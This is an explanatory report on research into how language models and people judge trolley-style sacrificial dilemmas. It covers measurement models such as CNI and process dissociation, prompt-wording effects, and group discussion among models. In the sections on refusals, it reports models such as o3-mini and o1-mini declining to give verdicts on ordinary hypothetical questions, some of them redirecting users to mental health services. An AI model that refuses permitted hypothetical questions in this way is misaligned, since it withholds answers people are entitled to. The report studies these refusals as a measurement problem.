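# How language models judge harming one person to save others, alone and in group discussion

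## The dilemmas and the two kinds of moral judgement

In a sacrificial dilemma, harming one person would prevent greater harm to others. Philosophers devised the best-known examples to test moral principles. Psychologists later used them to study how people make moral judgements, and researchers now put them to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some researchers question one model at a time, while others let several models discuss a case before each gives its verdict. They classify the answers as psychologists classify people's: a judgement is utilitarian if it accepts the harm because the outcome is better overall, and deontological if it rejects the harm because it breaks a moral rule or duty, whatever the outcome.

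### The switch and the footbridge

The dilemmas go back to *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (Foot, 1967). Foot imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only choose between two tracks. The tram will kill five workmen if he takes the first track and one if he takes the second. She compared this case with that of a judge facing rioters who hold five hostages and demand a culprit for a crime. The judge can save the hostages only by framing an innocent man and executing him. Both choices exchange one life for five, yet nearly everyone says the driver should steer towards the one man, while the judge's plan appals most people.

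One traditional explanation is the doctrine of double effect, which distinguishes harm a person intends, as an end or as a means, from harm the person only foresees. The judge needs someone to die, but the driver does not. Foot remarked that if the man on the track clung to the side of the tunnel, the driver would not climb down and kill him with a crowbar. Foot took this explanation seriously but preferred another, based on the difference between a negative duty not to injure people and a positive duty to aid them. The driver will injure someone either way, and so should injure as few people as possible. The judge would be injuring someone to aid others, and the duty to aid is generally weaker than the duty not to injure.

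Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, found a gap in this solution by replacing the driver with a passer-by standing next to a switch. A bystander who leaves the switch alone lets five people die but kills nobody. If killing one is worse than letting five die, the bystander must not touch the switch, but Thomson thought it plain that the bystander may. Later researchers call this the switch case and usually pair it with the footbridge case, in which a trolley is heading for five workmen and the only way to stop it is to push a very heavy man off a bridge into its path. Everyone Thomson asked about that case said that pushing him would be wrong.

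Thomson tested whether pushing the man is wrong because it uses him as a mere means. In her variant, the side track loops back towards the five, and only the body of the single workman stops the trolley from reaching them. The bystander then needs the workman there as much as the person on the bridge needs the heavy man, yet turning the trolley still seemed permissible to Thomson, if less comfortable. Her own explanation appealed to rights. The bystander redirects an existing threat onto fewer people, and turning a trolley does not in itself wrong anyone. If the trolley somehow missed the workman, he would have no complaint, whereas shoving a man off a bridge infringes his rights even if he lands unhurt.

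Philosophers have not settled the matter. Thomson eventually abandoned this view and denied that the bystander may turn the trolley, as Lillehammer recounts in *The Trolley Problem*, a later collection of essays with the same title.

People's answers to these dilemmas are more consistent than the explanations for them. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) collected responses from 70,000 visitors to a website. Averaged over countries, 81% would sacrifice the one person in the switch case, 72% in the loop variant and 51% on the footbridge, and the order was the same in every country. The percentages themselves may differ with the sample. The researchers estimate that a third of their volunteers were young, college-educated men. When Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) asked 130 younger and older adults in Japan for *Large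 Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, 64.61% found the sacrifice appropriate in the switch case and only 26.92% on the footbridge. Whether a model is "more utilitarian than people" therefore depends a good deal on which people it is compared with.

### Verdicts and theories

Utilitarianism is the theory that the right act is the one with the best consequences for everyone's welfare, counting each person equally. Deontology is a family of theories in which duties and rights limit what anyone may do to achieve a good result. If the outcomes in the footbridge case differ only in the number of deaths, a utilitarian would push. A deontologist can agree that one death is better than five and still hold that nobody may push a person to save the others.

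The names of the theories have become names for answers, but a person can easily give an answer without holding the theory it is named after. Foot and Thomson both approved of sacrificing the one man on the track, so a psychologist scoring their answers would have marked them as utilitarian, though neither argued as a utilitarian. Thomson started from the premise that "Rights trump utilities" and treated the permission to turn the trolley as an exception that needed its own defence.

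In a pilot study described in *Can cognitive psychological research on reasoning enhance the discussion around moral judgments?*, more than 60% of participants were willing to pull the lever in the trolley case, but only one out of almost 200 would, as a doctor, kill a patient and use his organs to cure five others. Both choices sacrifice one person to save five, so someone who accepts the first and rejects the second is not following a rule of saving the greatest number. Kahane (2015), in *Sidetracked by trolleys*, concluded more generally that so-called utilitarian judgements lack essential features of a utilitarian outlook, and that commonsense moral notions explain them better. *Are people really less moral in their foreign language?* similarly notes that an answer can be consistent with a philosophical position without that position having caused it.

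Rejections are no easier to interpret. A person may refuse to push because they believe killing is wrong, because the thought revolts them, or because doing nothing feels safer than acting. A single yes or no can't distinguish these motives, so researchers have built scales and statistical models to separate them.

### Personal and impersonal harm

While Foot and Thomson asked what justifies treating the two cases differently, psychologists began by asking why people do so. Greene and colleagues (2001), in *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment*, proposed that the thought of pushing a man to his death stirs emotion in a way that the thought of hitting a switch does not.

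To test this, they ran two experiments, each with nine people who lay in a brain scanner and judged 60 dilemmas, pressing a button to call each proposed action "appropriate" or "inappropriate". Two coders had already sorted the moral dilemmas into personal and impersonal. A dilemma was personal if the action could reasonably be expected to cause serious bodily harm to a particular person or to members of a particular group, and if that harm did not come from deflecting an existing threat onto someone else. All other moral dilemmas were impersonal. The last condition reflects the idea that a person who diverts a trolley has only "edited" a harm, whereas a person who pushes someone has "authored" it.

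Brain areas that earlier studies had linked with emotion were more active during the personal dilemmas. Reaction times, which the team analysed in the second experiment, also fitted the hypothesis. In personal dilemmas, participants took longer to answer "appropriate" than "inappropriate", as if they had to overcome a feeling. The other dilemmas showed no such significant difference. The team included cases to test whether people were slow only because their answer was unusual, as approving of the push is. In one, a baby's crying will lead enemy soldiers to a hiding place, where they will kill everyone, including the baby. Most participants judged it appropriate to smother the baby, and those who did still took a long time to answer.

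The reaction times came from only nine people, and the categories were rough. The impersonal group included keeping the money from a lost wallet, which doesn't involve sacrificing anyone's life. Greene and colleagues called the distinction a useful "first cut". Later researchers often use the terms more narrowly, for two versions of a sacrificial dilemma. In the personal version someone harms the victim directly, and in the impersonal version the harm is indirect.

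*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025), which reports the main experiment on discussion among models, includes a matched pair of dilemmas that illustrates the narrower distinction. In both, a doctor learns that a patient intends to spread a fatal illness, and the law gives the doctor no means of preventing it. In the personal version, which appears on the paper's conference poster, the doctor considers poisoning the patient. In the impersonal version, the doctor considers pressing a hospital override that will automatically end the patient's life.

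The two versions of the doctor's case differ only in how direct the act is, because the death is the means of saving the others in both. The switch and the footbridge differ in two ways, as Awad and colleagues point out. In the footbridge case, the death is a means of saving the five rather than a side effect, and the agent has to use personal force. However, the override in the doctor's case would probably also count as personal under the 2001 coding rules, because it kills a particular patient and does not deflect an existing threat onto anyone. The patient is also the source of the danger, unlike the workman on the side track or the man on the bridge. "Impersonal" therefore covers somewhat different cases in different studies, and a finding about one set may not hold for another.

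### Emotion against calculation

This work led to the dual-process account of moral judgement. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, a critique of the theory, describes two independent decision processes at its core. A fast, effortless emotional process typically supports deontological verdicts, and a slow, effortful cognitive process typically supports utilitarian ones. On this account, people considering the footbridge first feel an aversion to pushing someone, which they have to override to approve of the push. The aversion is weaker at the switch, so they decide by comparing five deaths with one. A second scanning study, *The neural bases of cognitive conflict and control in moral judgment* (2004), reported that regions associated with abstract reasoning and cognitive control are also involved in difficult personal dilemmas, where a utilitarian answer requires a personal violation.

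The two-process account does not depend on the sorting of cases into personal and impersonal. Greene made this point in a reply to critics, and it is fair, because two processes could still compete even if the line between the categories were in the wrong place.

Research by Bago and De Neys (2019), summarised by Tamura and colleagues, poses a more serious challenge. It found that utilitarian answers to emotionally weighty dilemmas could arise intuitively, without slow correction of an earlier deontological response. Both considerations may be competing intuitions from the start. If so, researchers cannot reliably infer deliberation from a utilitarian answer or the dominance of emotion from a quick one. Other researchers object that the dual-process account has too few processes, which would make it more incomplete than wrong. They argue that sensitivity to consequences, sensitivity to norms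 and a general preference for inaction can each affect an answer.

The account also mainly concerns first verdicts and explains little about what happens when someone argues back. Tamura and colleagues tried to extend it by showing each participant a counterargument, written by ChatGPT, to the verdict they had just given. If emotion sustains the footbridge verdict, argument should change it less often than the switch verdict. In the switch case, 32.31% of participants reversed their verdict, compared with 36.92% in the footbridge case, and the difference was not significant. The study could have missed a modest difference, but its results do not support the idea that argument works only in the less emotional case.

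None of this necessarily applies to language models. A model can reproduce the human pattern of answers without anything like the human causes, because it has learned from text in which people react to such cases. Keshmirian and colleagues use "mechanism" to mean a pattern in a model's outputs across conditions, and make no claim about cognitive processes.

### Language models as respondents

A language model produces text piece by piece. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next piece, and the software picks one, usually with some randomness. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks something other than the most likely piece. The same model can therefore accept a sacrifice on one run and reject it on the next, even when the question is identical. In the first version of their paper (July 2025), Keshmirian and colleagues set the temperature to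 0.7 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, left the other models at their default settings, and ran each trial three times. Repeated runs like these show the spread of a model's answers, which describes the model better than any single answer.

During pretraining, a model learns to predict a very large body of text. In later training, its developers steer its behaviour, including the values its answers express and the requests it turns down. Refusals to give any verdict usually stem from this later training, and deontological verdicts may too. Keshmirian and colleagues expected models to be especially sensitive to direct, active harm because of their safety protocols, a very different reason from the aversion that Greene and colleagues proposed for people. Two models with similar pretraining can also respond differently to a dilemma because their developers made different choices in later training.

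Two of the six models in the July 2025 version, QwQ and Qwen3, are reasoning models, which their developers have trained to write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. This written reasoning is only analogous to the slow process of the dual-process account, so the expectation that it leads to more utilitarian verdicts needs testing.

An "agent" in a discussion is a call to a model, with a name and a prompt. In the experiment by Keshmirian and colleagues, the prompt contains the dilemma, the names of the other participants, the transcript so far, and instructions for the agent to add a detailed response, adjust its opinion if the arguments warrant it, and finish by rating how acceptable the act is. The agents may all be copies of one model. They share no memory apart from the transcript, so one agent can influence another only through the written text. After the last round, each agent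 receives the transcript again and gives a rating that the others will not see.

This is the group condition. In the solo condition, the model receives only the dilemma and gives its argument and rating in one response. The group condition adds both other agents and an instruction to reach a consensus. A shift between solo and group ratings could therefore come from the arguments, from pressure to agree, or from writing more about the case.

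This report covers how language models judge these dilemmas alone, how much their judgements depend on the model and the wording, and what changes when several models discuss a case.

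## Measures that separate outcomes, rules and inaction

A person who approves of pushing a man off a footbridge to save five workmen may care a great deal about the five, care little about the rule against killing, or prefer acting to standing by. Gawronski and Ng (2024), in *Beyond Trolleyology*, attribute this ambiguity to two features of standard sacrificial dilemmas. Accepting the better outcome always means breaking the rule, so a single answer can't separate concern for outcomes from concern for rules. The better outcome also usually requires an action, whereas a person can follow the rule by doing nothing.

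Research on psychopathy shows why it is useful to measure sensitivity to consequences separately from sensitivity to moral norms. People with strong psychopathic traits accept more sacrifices than other people do, so they are usually labelled more utilitarian, though few would expect them to care more about strangers' welfare. Gawronski and Ng pooled studies that measured these sensitivities separately and found that psychopathic traits went with much weaker sensitivity to moral norms (a correlation of −0.45) and slightly weaker sensitivity to consequences (−0.15). People with these traits apparently gave more "utilitarian" answers because they were less concerned about breaking moral norms.

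Gawronski and Ng show the role of inaction by reversing the footbridge case. The man is already about to fall in front of the trolley, and a bystander could grab his arm. The five survive if the bystander does nothing, but the norm of helping a person in danger requires action. Someone who would neither push the man nor grab his arm may just be reluctant to intervene, since failing to grab his arm lets him die.

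### Process dissociation

Conway and Gawronski (2013) adapted process dissociation, a method from memory research, to moral dilemmas. The method compares two kinds of dilemma. In an incongruent dilemma, such as the footbridge, the harm leads to a better outcome but breaks the rule against harming. In a congruent dilemma, the harm brings no overall benefit, so both the outcome and the rule count against it. A respondent guided by outcomes will accept the harm only in incongruent dilemmas, while a respondent guided by the rule will reject it in both kinds.

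The method describes each respondent with two probabilities. With probability U, outcomes settle the answer. If they do not, the rule settles it with probability D, and the respondent rejects the harm. If neither does, the respondent accepts the harm. This gives two equations:

P(reject | congruent) = U + (1 − U)D

P(reject | incongruent) = (1 − U)D

Solving them gives the two scores:

U = P(reject | congruent) − P(reject | incongruent)

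D = P(reject | incongruent) / (1 − U)

Someone who rejects the harm in 80% of congruent dilemmas and 50% of incongruent ones has a U of 0.3 and a D of 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71.

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, used the method with 124 people who discussed 20 dilemmas with a chatbot that the team had built to reason from either duties or outcomes. After the discussions, people who had talked with the duty-based chatbot had a higher D and about the same U, while those who had talked with the outcome-based chatbot had a higher U and about the same D. A count of utilitarian answers would have shown the two groups moving in opposite directions, but not that a different attitude had changed in each.

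However, process dissociation assumes that people who reject harm in every dilemma do so because of the rule. The rule forbids acting in all of the method's dilemmas, so a person who dislikes intervening will also get a high D.

### The CNI model

To separate rules from inaction, Gawronski, Armstrong and colleagues (2017) added dilemmas in which a norm requires the act. Their statistical model, CNI, splits the answers into sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to norms (N) and a general preference for inaction (I). It requires four versions of each story.

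One story, told in four versions, is about a hospital director and a foreign volunteer who has caught a rare virus. In two versions, the director can stop the virus from spreading by giving her a drug that will kill her, which a norm forbids. In the other two, she will die unless the director lets her leave quarantine for treatment at home. A norm requires letting her go, but doing so risks spreading the virus. In each pair, the virus either kills children and old people or only causes stomach cramps, which determines whether acting would do more good than harm.

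The model arranges the possible answers as a tree with three branching points. With probability C, the respondent answers in line with the consequences, acting if the benefits are greater and refraining if the costs are. If not, the respondent answers in line with the norm with probability N. If neither consequences nor norm settles the answer, the respondent refrains with probability I and acts with probability 1 − I. Adding up the branches that end in action gives four equations, which Liu and Liao (2021), in *CAN Algorithm*, write out:

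| The norm | Consequences of acting | P(act) |
|---|---|---|
| forbids the act | benefits greater | C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) |
| forbids the act | costs greater | (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) |
| requires the act | benefits greater | C + (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) |
| requires the act | costs greater | (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) |

A computer program searches for the values of C, N and I that best reproduce how often respondents chose to act in each version. C and N range from 0 (no sensitivity) to 1. For I, 0.5 is neutral and higher values mean a preference for inaction.

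Suppose that C is 0.3 and that N and I are both 0.5. The respondent then accepts a forbidden but beneficial act, the type to which the footbridge belongs, with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.475. If the probability later rises to 0.625, the respondent looks more utilitarian. But C may have risen to 0.5, N may have fallen to about 0.07, or I may have fallen to about 0.07. The other versions show which:

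| Dilemma | Start | C rises | N falls | I falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden, benefits greater | 0.475 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Forbidden, costs greater | 0.175 | 0.125 | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| Required, benefits greater | 0.825 | 0.875 | 0.675 | 0.975 |
| Required, costs greater | 0.525 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.675 |

Among forbidden acts, only those whose costs exceed their benefits distinguish a rise in C from a fall in N. A respondent who has become more sensitive to consequences accepts fewer of these acts (0.125), while one who cares less about the norm accepts more (0.325). Forbidden acts alone cannot distinguish a fall in N from a fall in I, because both changes produce the same probabilities in the two rows for forbidden acts. Process dissociation uses only those rows, so it would give a D of about 0.54 in either case. In terms of the CNI model, D combines N and I as N + (1 − N)I.

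Real respondents can have a similar acceptance rate with different values of C, N and I. In *More utilitarian judgment in Internet addiction?*, a study of people with and without Internet addiction, the whole-sample estimates were 0.12 for C, 0.25 for N and 0.45 for I. By the first equation, people with these values would accept about 48% of forbidden but beneficial acts, almost the same as the respondent in the example, whose C is more than twice as high.

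The parameters also help to explain the gap between verdicts on the switch and the footbridge. Gawronski and Ng reanalysed the answers of 702 Polish participants who had judged both cases and the CNI dilemmas. C was more closely related to verdicts on the switch, and N to verdicts on the footbridge. A preference for inaction (I) predicted rejection only on the footbridge. This last result calls for some caution because I is the least reliable of the three measures. When American participants took the test twice, a month apart, their scores correlated at 0.81 for C and 0.84 for N, but only 0.41 for I.

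### Objections to the CNI model

Critics of the model, including Baron and Goodwin, point out that participants often disagree with the researchers about which option a norm supports or which has the better consequences. If so, C and N may not measure what their names suggest. Gawronski and Ng reply that the parameters describe patterns of answers, not what respondents consciously consider. They also cite a check of each story, which found that answers varied with consequences and norms as intended in every story except one about an abduction. They advise researchers to drop that story, which leaves 11 stories and 44 dilemmas. The reply is sound, but it narrows what a result can mean. A high N shows that answers track the norm but doesn't explain why they do.

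Liu and Liao object to the order of the tree. They argue that a respondent who settled the consequences before looking at the norm would never feel torn between them, so the two should operate side by side. Gawronski and Ng answer that the order is arbitrary and does not describe a mental sequence. A tree with N before C fits any set of answers equally well, and when researchers reanalysed the original data that way, all the results held.

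The order can still affect which parameters appear to change. In the worked example, C rises from 0.3 to 0.5 while N stays at 0.5. With N first in the tree, C rises from 0.46 to 0.67 and N falls from 0.35 to 0.25 for the same answers. A finding that only one parameter has changed is therefore more convincing if it holds under both orders.

Liu and Liao's alternative, the CAN algorithm, does not use the tree. Its C score is the difference in acceptance between acts that do more good than harm and acts that do more harm than good. The N score is the difference in acceptance between required and forbidden acts, and the A score is the overall rate of acting. These scores are easy to calculate for one respondent, but they often correlate strongly, so Gawronski and Ng advise researchers to control for the other two when testing any one.

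Critics also object that the estimate of I depends entirely on "perverse responses", answers that go against both the consequences and the norm. Respondents give one when they act although both oppose it, or refrain although both favour it. In the equations, I is the proportion of these answers that are failures to act. Gawronski and Ng dislike the label, since a person may sincerely think that causing harm is worse than allowing it, but they accept that the program cannot estimate the other two parameters if a respondent always follows the consequences or always follows the norm. Language models that answer very consistently could easily have this problem.

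The model also assumes that a norm has the same force whether it forbids or requires an act. Many people think killing someone is worse than failing to save someone. Gawronski and Ng say that I captures this asymmetry, but I then combines a reluctance to act with a moral view about killing and letting die. They concede that the original task cannot test the assumption. Other researchers tried to test it by letting participants skip dilemmas and estimating N separately for the two kinds of norm. Surprisingly, norms that required an act had more influence than norms that forbade one. Gawronski and Ng suspect that the option to skip distorted the results, since 74% of skips were on dilemmas in which consequences and norm conflict. A language model's refusals could distort results in a similar way if they occur mostly on those dilemmas.

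### Dilemmas from historical events

Runaway trolleys are also unlike anything most people will face. The CNI stories draw on real controversies, such as the return of an American doctor with Ebola to the United States in 2014. Körner and Deutsch (2022), in *Deontology and Utilitarianism in Real Life*, built a separate set of dilemmas from historical events. In two studies with 789 participants in total, people found these dilemmas more realistic, less absurd and more engaging than the usual ones.

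*Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* adapted 13 of these cases. The decisions include whether to buy stolen financial records to convict tax evaders, whether to resign from a laboratory that tests on animals, and whether to legalise physician-assisted suicide. In some cases acting produces the better outcome, and in others acting keeps the rule. *The Decision Process Scale (DPS)* adds a case of the second kind, in which a surgeon must decide whether to give a heart to the older patient who is next on the waiting list or to a younger one with a better chance of survival. Acting here means following the list, which keeps the rule.

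Researchers can check whether a respondent favours better outcomes or merely favours acting by including both cases in which acting brings the better outcome and cases in which it doesn't. Keshmirian and colleagues describe a set of 32 dilemmas involving killing, other harm or saving, each with a utilitarian or deontological orientation. Their July 2025 version reports results for utilitarian cases of killing and of other harm. If "utilitarian" marks the cases in which acting brings the better outcome, as their descriptions suggest, this selection doesn't control for a general preference for acting or for inaction. It does test whether a judgement about killing extends to lesser harms.

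Tests based on historical cases rely on respondents judging the situation as described. A language model's training data may include accounts of the real event, what happened next and what commentators thought of it. The model's answer could then partly repeat the public verdict.

### The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale

None of these dilemmas tests every part of utilitarianism. The six people in the footbridge case are all strangers, so the case cannot show whether someone would give a stranger's welfare the same weight as their own or their family's, or would give up anything for people far away. For this reason, Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2017) argue in *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* that even process dissociation misses the core of the theory.

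Their Oxford Utilitarianism Scale replaces dilemmas with nine general statements, which respondents rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Five measure impartial beneficence, or equal concern for everyone's welfare. An example is that it is wrong to keep money one does not really need if it could go to causes that help others effectively. The other four measure instrumental harm, the willingness to harm some people for the greater good. An example is that torturing an innocent person would be permissible if this were necessary to find a bomb that would kill hundreds.

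The team started with 94 candidate statements, asked 11 moral philosophers to review them, and gave 960 people online a revised list of 77. Statistical analysis of the answers produced the two subscales, which the team confirmed in a further sample of 282 people. In that sample, agreement with an explicit statement of utilitarianism correlated at 0.37 with impartial beneficence and at 0.16 with instrumental harm. Among ordinary people, the two attitudes were largely independent, and those with more empathic concern tended to score higher on impartial beneficence but lower on instrumental harm. Among moral philosophers, the two attitudes were closely associated, as one would expect of people who hold the theory as a whole.

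The subscales do not correspond neatly to the parameters of the CNI model. Gawronski and Ng pooled six studies and found that instrumental harm had a strong negative correlation with N, sensitivity to norms (−0.44), but almost no correlation with C, sensitivity to consequences (0.06, not significant). Impartial beneficence had no significant correlation with C either. People who agree that harm can serve the greater good seem mainly to be less bound by norms, and do not choose the better outcome more reliably.

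The scale is based on the assumption that respondents have a fairly stable moral outlook and that their agreement with general statements reveals it. Kahane and colleagues warn that people often cannot identify the principles behind their judgements, and reject principles in concrete cases that they accept in the abstract. Two of the statements on impartial beneficence concern giving up a leg or a kidney, and another concerns spare money. A language model that agrees with them endorses sacrifices it will never have to make, so its ratings show which moral claims it supports but not whether it is willing to make sacrifices.

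### Ratings in place of choices

The Oxford scale uses ratings from 1 to 7, whereas the CNI model is fitted to how often a respondent chooses to act. In the July 2025 version of their paper, Keshmirian and colleagues asked language models for acceptability ratings of the CNI dilemmas rather than choices. They compared the solo and group conditions within each of the four dilemma types but did not estimate C, N and I from the model's equations.

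Ratings register a move from 2 to 3 that a yes-or-no question would miss, but they don't measure the probability of acting. Researchers could convert ratings into choices by picking a cut-off, but then a move from 2 to 3 disappears while a move from 4 to 5 may count as a complete reversal. They would also have to decide how to classify 4, "neither acceptable nor unacceptable". They could instead calculate differences between average ratings, much as the CAN algorithm does with choices, but these would not be the parameters of the CNI model, and there would be no test of whether the model fits. The neutral point of I also has no clear equivalent in ratings, because a rating of 2 for an act doesn't show that the model would rate doing nothing as right. It might rate both options as bad.

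A rise in ratings for acts that are both beneficial and in line with the norm is especially hard to interpret. Keshmirian and colleagues infer from one that groups are more sensitive to consequences. The equations give the probability of refusing such an act as (1 − C)(1 − N)I, so acceptance can rise because C or N has risen or because I has fallen. To single out C, researchers would have to show that the gap in acceptance between acts with greater benefits and acts with greater costs has widened.

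The wording of the question also matters. In the studies that Gawronski and Ng pooled, people were less sensitive to norms and more inclined towards inaction when asked what they would do than when asked what was acceptable. These two differences tend to cancel out in ordinary sacrificial dilemmas, so the questions can seem interchangeable. A model's acceptability ratings are therefore a poor guide to what it would choose as an agent.

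Wu and Deng (2025), in *What Counts Underlying LLMs’ Moral Dilemma Judgments?*, put all 48 dilemmas of the extended set to three language models, ten times each, and fitted the CNI model's equations to their yes-or-no answers. Qwen-1.5-14B, answering alone and unobserved, never accepted a forbidden act and accepted about half of the required ones. The fitted values were 0 for C, 0.5 for N and 1 for I. On this reading, Qwen respects norms moderately and otherwise always prefers inaction. The same answers also fit a respondent who treats prohibitions as absolute and duties to help as optional, an asymmetry that the CNI model cannot separate from a preference for inaction.

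The ten repetitions probably added little information, because Wu and Deng set the temperature to zero, which leaves little randomness in the answers. Of the 24 acceptance rates they give for models answering alone, 23 are multiples of one twelfth, as expected if each model answered each of the 12 stories the same way every time. The 480 answers in each condition then amount to little more than 48 separate observations, so C, N and I are more uncertain than a calculation from 480 would suggest.

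## How wording, refusals and timing change a model's answer

Repeating a prompt shows how often a model gives each answer, but not whether it would answer the same way if asked differently. A researcher has to decide whether to ask what someone should do or what is permissible, whether to name a famous case or describe it, which option to list first, and how to count a response that contains no verdict. In some experiments, these decisions changed the result more than the choice of model did.

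### One prompt, a thousand times

*Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* (Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl, 2025) tested whether models that reason better also give more utilitarian answers. It compared two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1-mini, on the switch and footbridge dilemmas, with 1,000 separate requests per model for each dilemma. The switch prompt began "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?" It then told the model to answer only with yes or no and to say how many people would die, to check that it had understood the case. The footbridge prompt had the same form.

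Some responses contained no verdict despite this instruction. The researchers separated those that discussed the difficulty of the choice from outright refusals.

| Model and dilemma | Yes | No | Discussion, no verdict | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, switch | 41.5% | 30.7% | 26.1% | 1.7% |
| o1-mini, switch | 99.2% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4o, footbridge | 0.0% | 89.0% | 9.2% | 1.8% |
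| o1-mini, footbridge | 40.1% | 19.4% | 7.4% | 33.1% |

Pfeffer and colleagues called this a "utilitarian turn". They wondered whether more logical models lean towards utilitarian arithmetic because respect for personal rights is harder to implement. With 1,000 requests, chance alone would rarely move a percentage by more than about three points, so the two models clearly differed on these prompts. But the researchers acknowledged that they had not varied the wording, and they presented their study as a call for a much larger research programme.

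### The same dilemmas in other words

Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, responded to that call by testing four OpenAI models. The study used the same version of GPT-4o as before and added GPT-4o-mini, which also had no special training in reasoning. It replaced o1-mini, which OpenAI had retired, with the reasoning models o3-mini and o3.

Himmelreich first repeated the original prompts, again with 1,000 requests per model and dilemma. The reasoning models still accepted the sacrifice in the switch case far more often than GPT-4o (100% for o3-mini and 87.2% for o3, against 30.3%), but so did GPT-4o-mini (99.2%). On the footbridge, o3-mini accepted the push in 3.4% of responses and refused to answer in 88.5%.

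The second experiment used four versions of each prompt, with 100 requests per model and version. The first was the original, the second listed the options as "No or Yes", the third described the scene instead of naming the dilemma, and the fourth replaced "Should I" with "Is it morally permissible to". The table gives the percentage of responses that accepted the sacrifice, with the percentage that gave no verdict, if any, in brackets.

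| Dilemma and model | Original | Options reversed | Scene described | "Morally permissible" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch, GPT-4o | 14 (69) | 14 (72) | 100 | 99 |
| Switch, GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 88 | 100 | 100 |
| Switch, o3-mini | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Switch, o3 | 86 (14) | 94 (6) | 94 (6) | 97 (2) |
| Footbridge, GPT-4o | 0 (3) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Footbridge, GPT-4o-mini | 7 | 0 | 0 | 92 |
| Footbridge, o3-mini | 2 (86) | 2 (52) | 71 | 53 |
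| Footbridge, o3 | 5 (55) | 6 (28) | 43 (30) | 9 (3) |

The measured difference between GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3-mini depends on which of these four prompts is used. In the switch case, o3-mini was 86 points more utilitarian under each of the first two prompts, but the difference was one point or none under the other two. On the footbridge, the difference was two points under the first two prompts, and 71 and 53 points under the others. When the prompt asked whether the push was permissible, the reasoning model o3 was 83 points less utilitarian than GPT-4o-mini. Larger samples would make each of these estimates more precise but would not bring them closer together.

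Himmelreich concludes that the switch case offers no support for a utilitarian turn. All four models almost always accept the sacrifice when the prompt describes the scene or asks about permissibility. Only the reasoning models give the same answer whatever the prompt. Himmelreich calls this a utilitarian default and says it may be more worrying than a turn, because a default does not respond to the features of a case.

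Himmelreich regards the hypothesis as partly confirmed for the footbridge case. Even this may overstate the evidence, since both reasoning models clearly exceed both of the other models only in the version that describes the scene. The models also differ in many ways besides reasoning, including size and release date.

Himmelreich attributes GPT-4o's low acceptance rate in the switch case to safety training, arguing that the model avoids the question "Should I pull the lever?" because it resembles a request for advice about a real killing. Refusals and evasions did make up 69% of responses to the original prompt. But GPT-4o answered yes every time to the prompt that described the scene and asked the same question, so the question alone does not trigger refusals. It may do so only when the prompt names the dilemma without describing it. The two prompts that removed the refusals also left out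 the request for a number of deaths, which may have contributed.

Refusals cannot account for the whole difference either, because something in the wording changed the verdicts as well as the refusal rate. Of the 31 responses to the original prompt that gave a verdict, 17 were against the sacrifice. When Himmelreich asked "Should you pull the lever?", GPT-4o gave a verdict in 97% of responses, and most of those verdicts (59% of all responses) were against it.

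The moral question in the fourth prompt is also different. An act can be permissible without being what a person should do, as in Thomson's argument that a bystander *may* turn the trolley. GPT-4o-mini called the push permissible in 92% of responses and recommended it in 7%, which is surprising but not contradictory. Describing a case instead of naming it produced a change from 14% to 100%, which is much harder to defend because the choice and the question stayed the same.

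Mentioning particular considerations in a prompt can also change a model's answer. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) offered 12 models a compromise and a reframed alternative in addition to the two sides of each dilemma. The original prompt told the models to consider ethics, feasibility and conflict resolution. When the prompt named no criteria, all 12 chose the two added options less often.

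### When the model gives no verdict

Pfeffer and colleagues included refusals in their table of results but left them out of their chart. Leaving them out raised o1-mini's acceptance of pushing the person off the footbridge from 40% to 60%. They reasoned that the refusals most likely came from restrictions on violent content. Some responses support this explanation. In 28 cases that Himmelreich found in the team's data, o1-mini mistook the footbridge prompt for a real crisis and referred the user to mental health services.

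*CORDA* (2026), a benchmark for moral reasoning, counts a refusal as choosing whatever happens by default, on the grounds that inaction has foreseeable consequences. This makes sense for a model that controls a real switch, since refusing would leave the five people to die. But it is misleading as a measure of moral judgement, because a refusal triggered by a safety filter reacting to the word "push" would count as a deontological judgement.

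In Himmelreich's larger run, o3-mini accepted the push in 3.4% of responses, rejected it in 8.1% and refused to answer in the rest. The acceptance rate stays at 3.4% if refusals count as rejections, but rises to 30% if they are excluded.

How researchers count refusals can also determine whether a change of wording appears to matter. When Himmelreich listed "No" before "Yes" in the smaller run, refusals by o3-mini fell from 86% to 52% and rejections rose from 12% to 46%, while acceptances stayed at 2%. The order appears to have no effect if refusals are counted as rejections, but acceptance falls from 14% to 4% if they are excluded.

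Counting all of o3-mini's refusals on the original footbridge prompt as rejections of the push gives an acceptance rate of 2%, and counting them all as acceptances gives 88%. The responses to that prompt are therefore consistent with almost any acceptance rate, including the 71% found when the prompt described the scene.

Deciding what counts as a refusal takes judgement. GPT-4o often began with an apology and then discussed the dilemma at length. Himmelreich followed the earlier study in counting such responses as discussion rather than refusals, which gave a refusal rate of 13.7% in the switch case. A stricter rule gave 43.6%, although the proportions of yes and no answers stayed the same.

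When a model declines to answer, researchers can press it for a verdict. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, a model that declined received a standard follow-up request to choose one of the options. This produces a complete set of answers, but the model gives some of them only because it was pressed. Unless researchers mark those answers, readers cannot tell them from verdicts the model gave at once.

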